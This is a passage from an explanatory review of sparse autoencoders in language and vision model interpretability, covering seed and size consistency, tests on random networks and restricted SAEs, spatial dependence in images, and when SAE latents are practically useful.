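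Agreement between seeds would not show that the learned features are the true ones either, because two SAEs can make the same mistake. L1 SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs, yet in the synthetic test with equal frequencies TopK found the true features while three other types did not.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the loss. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it could also arise because an SAE can cut a curved feature into pieces in many equally good ways. This seems unlikely to explain much of the disagreement for simple circles. Suppose two SAEs each cover a circle with four evenly spaced latents, and one set is rotated by half a step. Every latent is then 45° from a partner, a cosine similarity of 0.71, so all of them could still pass the 0.7 threshold. With more latents, the match would be closer. Larger mismatches are possible when the curved feature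 has more dimensions or when an SAE uses many overlapping latents for each point.

### Changing the number of latents

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

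Some inserted latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE must have lacked the information they carried. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the 768-latent SAE resembled it. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE. Other inserted latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. The researchers could use these to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE, and sometimes one latent replaced several.

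Smaller SAEs miss features, as expected if there is a long list of true features that larger SAEs gradually fill in. A more serious question is whether the latents can be divided into simpler parts. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the SAE with 49,152 latents, describing each vector as a sum of a few simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into vectors for scientists, Germany, famous people and words that start with E, among others. The language model GPT-4o-mini then received the descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

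The parts are clearly meaningful, but they explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. The unexplained variance could include something specific to Einstein. If so, "Einstein" could be a feature in its own right whose direction resembles those of related features, and the experiment would give the same result.

If general features disappear only because an SAE has too few latents, they should return in a larger one. Peng and colleagues also tested this with SAEs for text embeddings, using word prefixes, geography and biological species, where the hierarchy is known. SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered the features best at every level. Some general features became harder to find as the SAE grew and then returned.

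This is compatible with the dog example, where absorption always lowers the L1 objective, because the objectives differ. Peng and colleagues' theory limits the number of active units but adds no penalty for using them, so a dog input can activate both "animal" and "dog" if the limit isn't reached. If it is, absorption frees a place for another feature, which may be why they stress choosing the level of sparsity correctly.

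They also trained SAEs on five different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across each pair, while PCA directions mostly did not match at all, and their match rate never exceeded 15%. SAEs therefore share considerably more features across training texts than PCA, which does not impose sparsity, but many latents still depend on the training text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* similarly reports that real SAEs satisfied its conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly violated them as the test data became less similar.

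### Random networks and random directions

The latents of an SAE usually have recognisable meanings, and many researchers have taken this as evidence that the SAE found the network's features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing: Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with their weights replaced by random numbers. They then scored how well a language model could explain the latents, much as O'Neill and colleagues did.

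In the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, the researchers fed a trained network a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated. The scores were close to chance, which shows that the test can give low scores.

This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which word it received. An SAE can find latents for single words in any random network, and an explanation like "fires on the word *Tuesday*" is easy to confirm. In line with this, latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. So a good explanation doesn't show that training created the feature. The experiment also doesn't show that latents from trained networks are artefacts, because an SAE that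 finds words in a random network is describing that network correctly.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and restricted the SAE. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 latents, and made three restricted versions:

- In one, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values.
- In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values.
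- In the last, the encoder vectors stayed random, and only the thresholds and the decoder could learn.

The restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well explanations predict a latent's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a labelled concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
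| Changing one attribute of an entity and no others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results seriously weaken any argument that rests on the scores alone. If an SAE with mostly random directions gets 0.87, then another SAE's score of 0.90 is weak evidence that its directions are right.

However, the restricted SAEs are less random than they sound. With fixed decoder vectors, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and the tests of explanations and of concept prediction depend only on that. If decoder vectors must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, they can still rotate by up to 37°. Among 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model, the nearest to any given feature has a similarity of about 0.1. It could reach roughly 0.67 within the 37° limit, nearly enough for Paulo and Belrose to count it as a match. The comparison therefore shows that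 correct directions barely improve scores on the tests, but not whether the fully trained SAEs have them.

### When neighbouring inputs depend on each other

SAE penalties treat each input separately. In the probabilistic reading of the L1 penalty, this amounts to assuming that features are independent both within an input and across inputs. Images violate this assumption, because if one patch shows grass, the patch beside it probably does too.

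Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling the patches of an image doesn't change the loss of an ordinary SAE. The training objective therefore doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole lawn over several latents that each cover scattered pieces of it. Their Spatial-SAE divides each patch's code into two parts. The encoder computes the first, smooth part from the neighbouring patches, and the loss penalises differences between neighbours in this part. The second part describes what is left, such as edges and small objects.

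A test on artificial images with known concepts compared Spatial-SAE with ordinary SAEs in 300 settings that varied how smooth and how local the concepts were. Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in all 300 settings for TopK and BatchTopK, 296 for JumpReLU and 257 for ReLU, an average of 288. Its reconstructions were better in every setting for JumpReLU and worse in every setting for the other three types. The neighbour penalty itself helped, since the same two-part design without it recovered the concepts less well.

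The researchers built these images so that concepts spread over neighbouring patches, which favours a method that uses this structure. But they didn't generate the images from the exact model that Spatial-SAE assumes, so the design doesn't guarantee the result. This finding shows that an SAE can miss true features if it ignores dependence that exists between its inputs.

The test on real images used activations from DINOv2, a vision model, and labels for regions such as grass or ceiling. It compared the latent that best detected each label with a linear probe trained on the labels. The score for TopK rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's. The latents therefore matched human categories more closely, though the vision model may not use those categories.

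Text has similar dependence, since a document about tax law stays on that subject for many tokens. Lubana and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of SAEs for language models.

### Useful without being unique

An SAE can be useful without finding the one true dictionary, because many uses need only some latents to be right, and the user can check those. The clearest check is to change a latent and see what the model does. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The latent evidently affects the model's output in the way its label suggests, but it may not be the model's true feature, since a direction that only partly overlaps with the true one could have the same effect.

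The weekday circles are a better example of an SAE that is useful despite its distortions. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the similarity of their decoder vectors, and found that some groups together reconstructed circles of days or months in the right order. Interventions confirmed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calculations such as adding days to a weekday. The SAE had split each circle among several latents, but their decoder vectors were similar enough for the grouping to recover it.

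Single latents can also predict properties of a text, as in the classification tests of BeFOND and other SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues' comparison shows that part of this ability doesn't depend on finding the right directions. This hardly matters for a practical classifier, which is judged by its accuracy on new examples, though a linear probe trained on labelled examples may work better if the property is known in advance.

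SAEs are more helpful when nobody knows what to look for. Bhalla and colleagues mention that researchers have used them to debug deployed networks and to pick out candidate biomarkers that a model of epigenetic data had learned. In such work, researchers use the SAE to form a hypothesis and then test it with a separate experiment, so a false latent wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features help with detection and intervention in particular settings, but that explaining the network's computation requires much stronger evidence.

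Other uses need a complete and correct list. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. The seed and size tests are a serious problem for this hope. If about a third of one SAE's latents appear in none of eight others, and a larger SAE has features that a smaller one lacks, not finding a latent for deception is very weak evidence that the model has no such feature. Finding a latent and showing that it changes the model's behaviour is much better evidence that the latent corresponds to something in the model.
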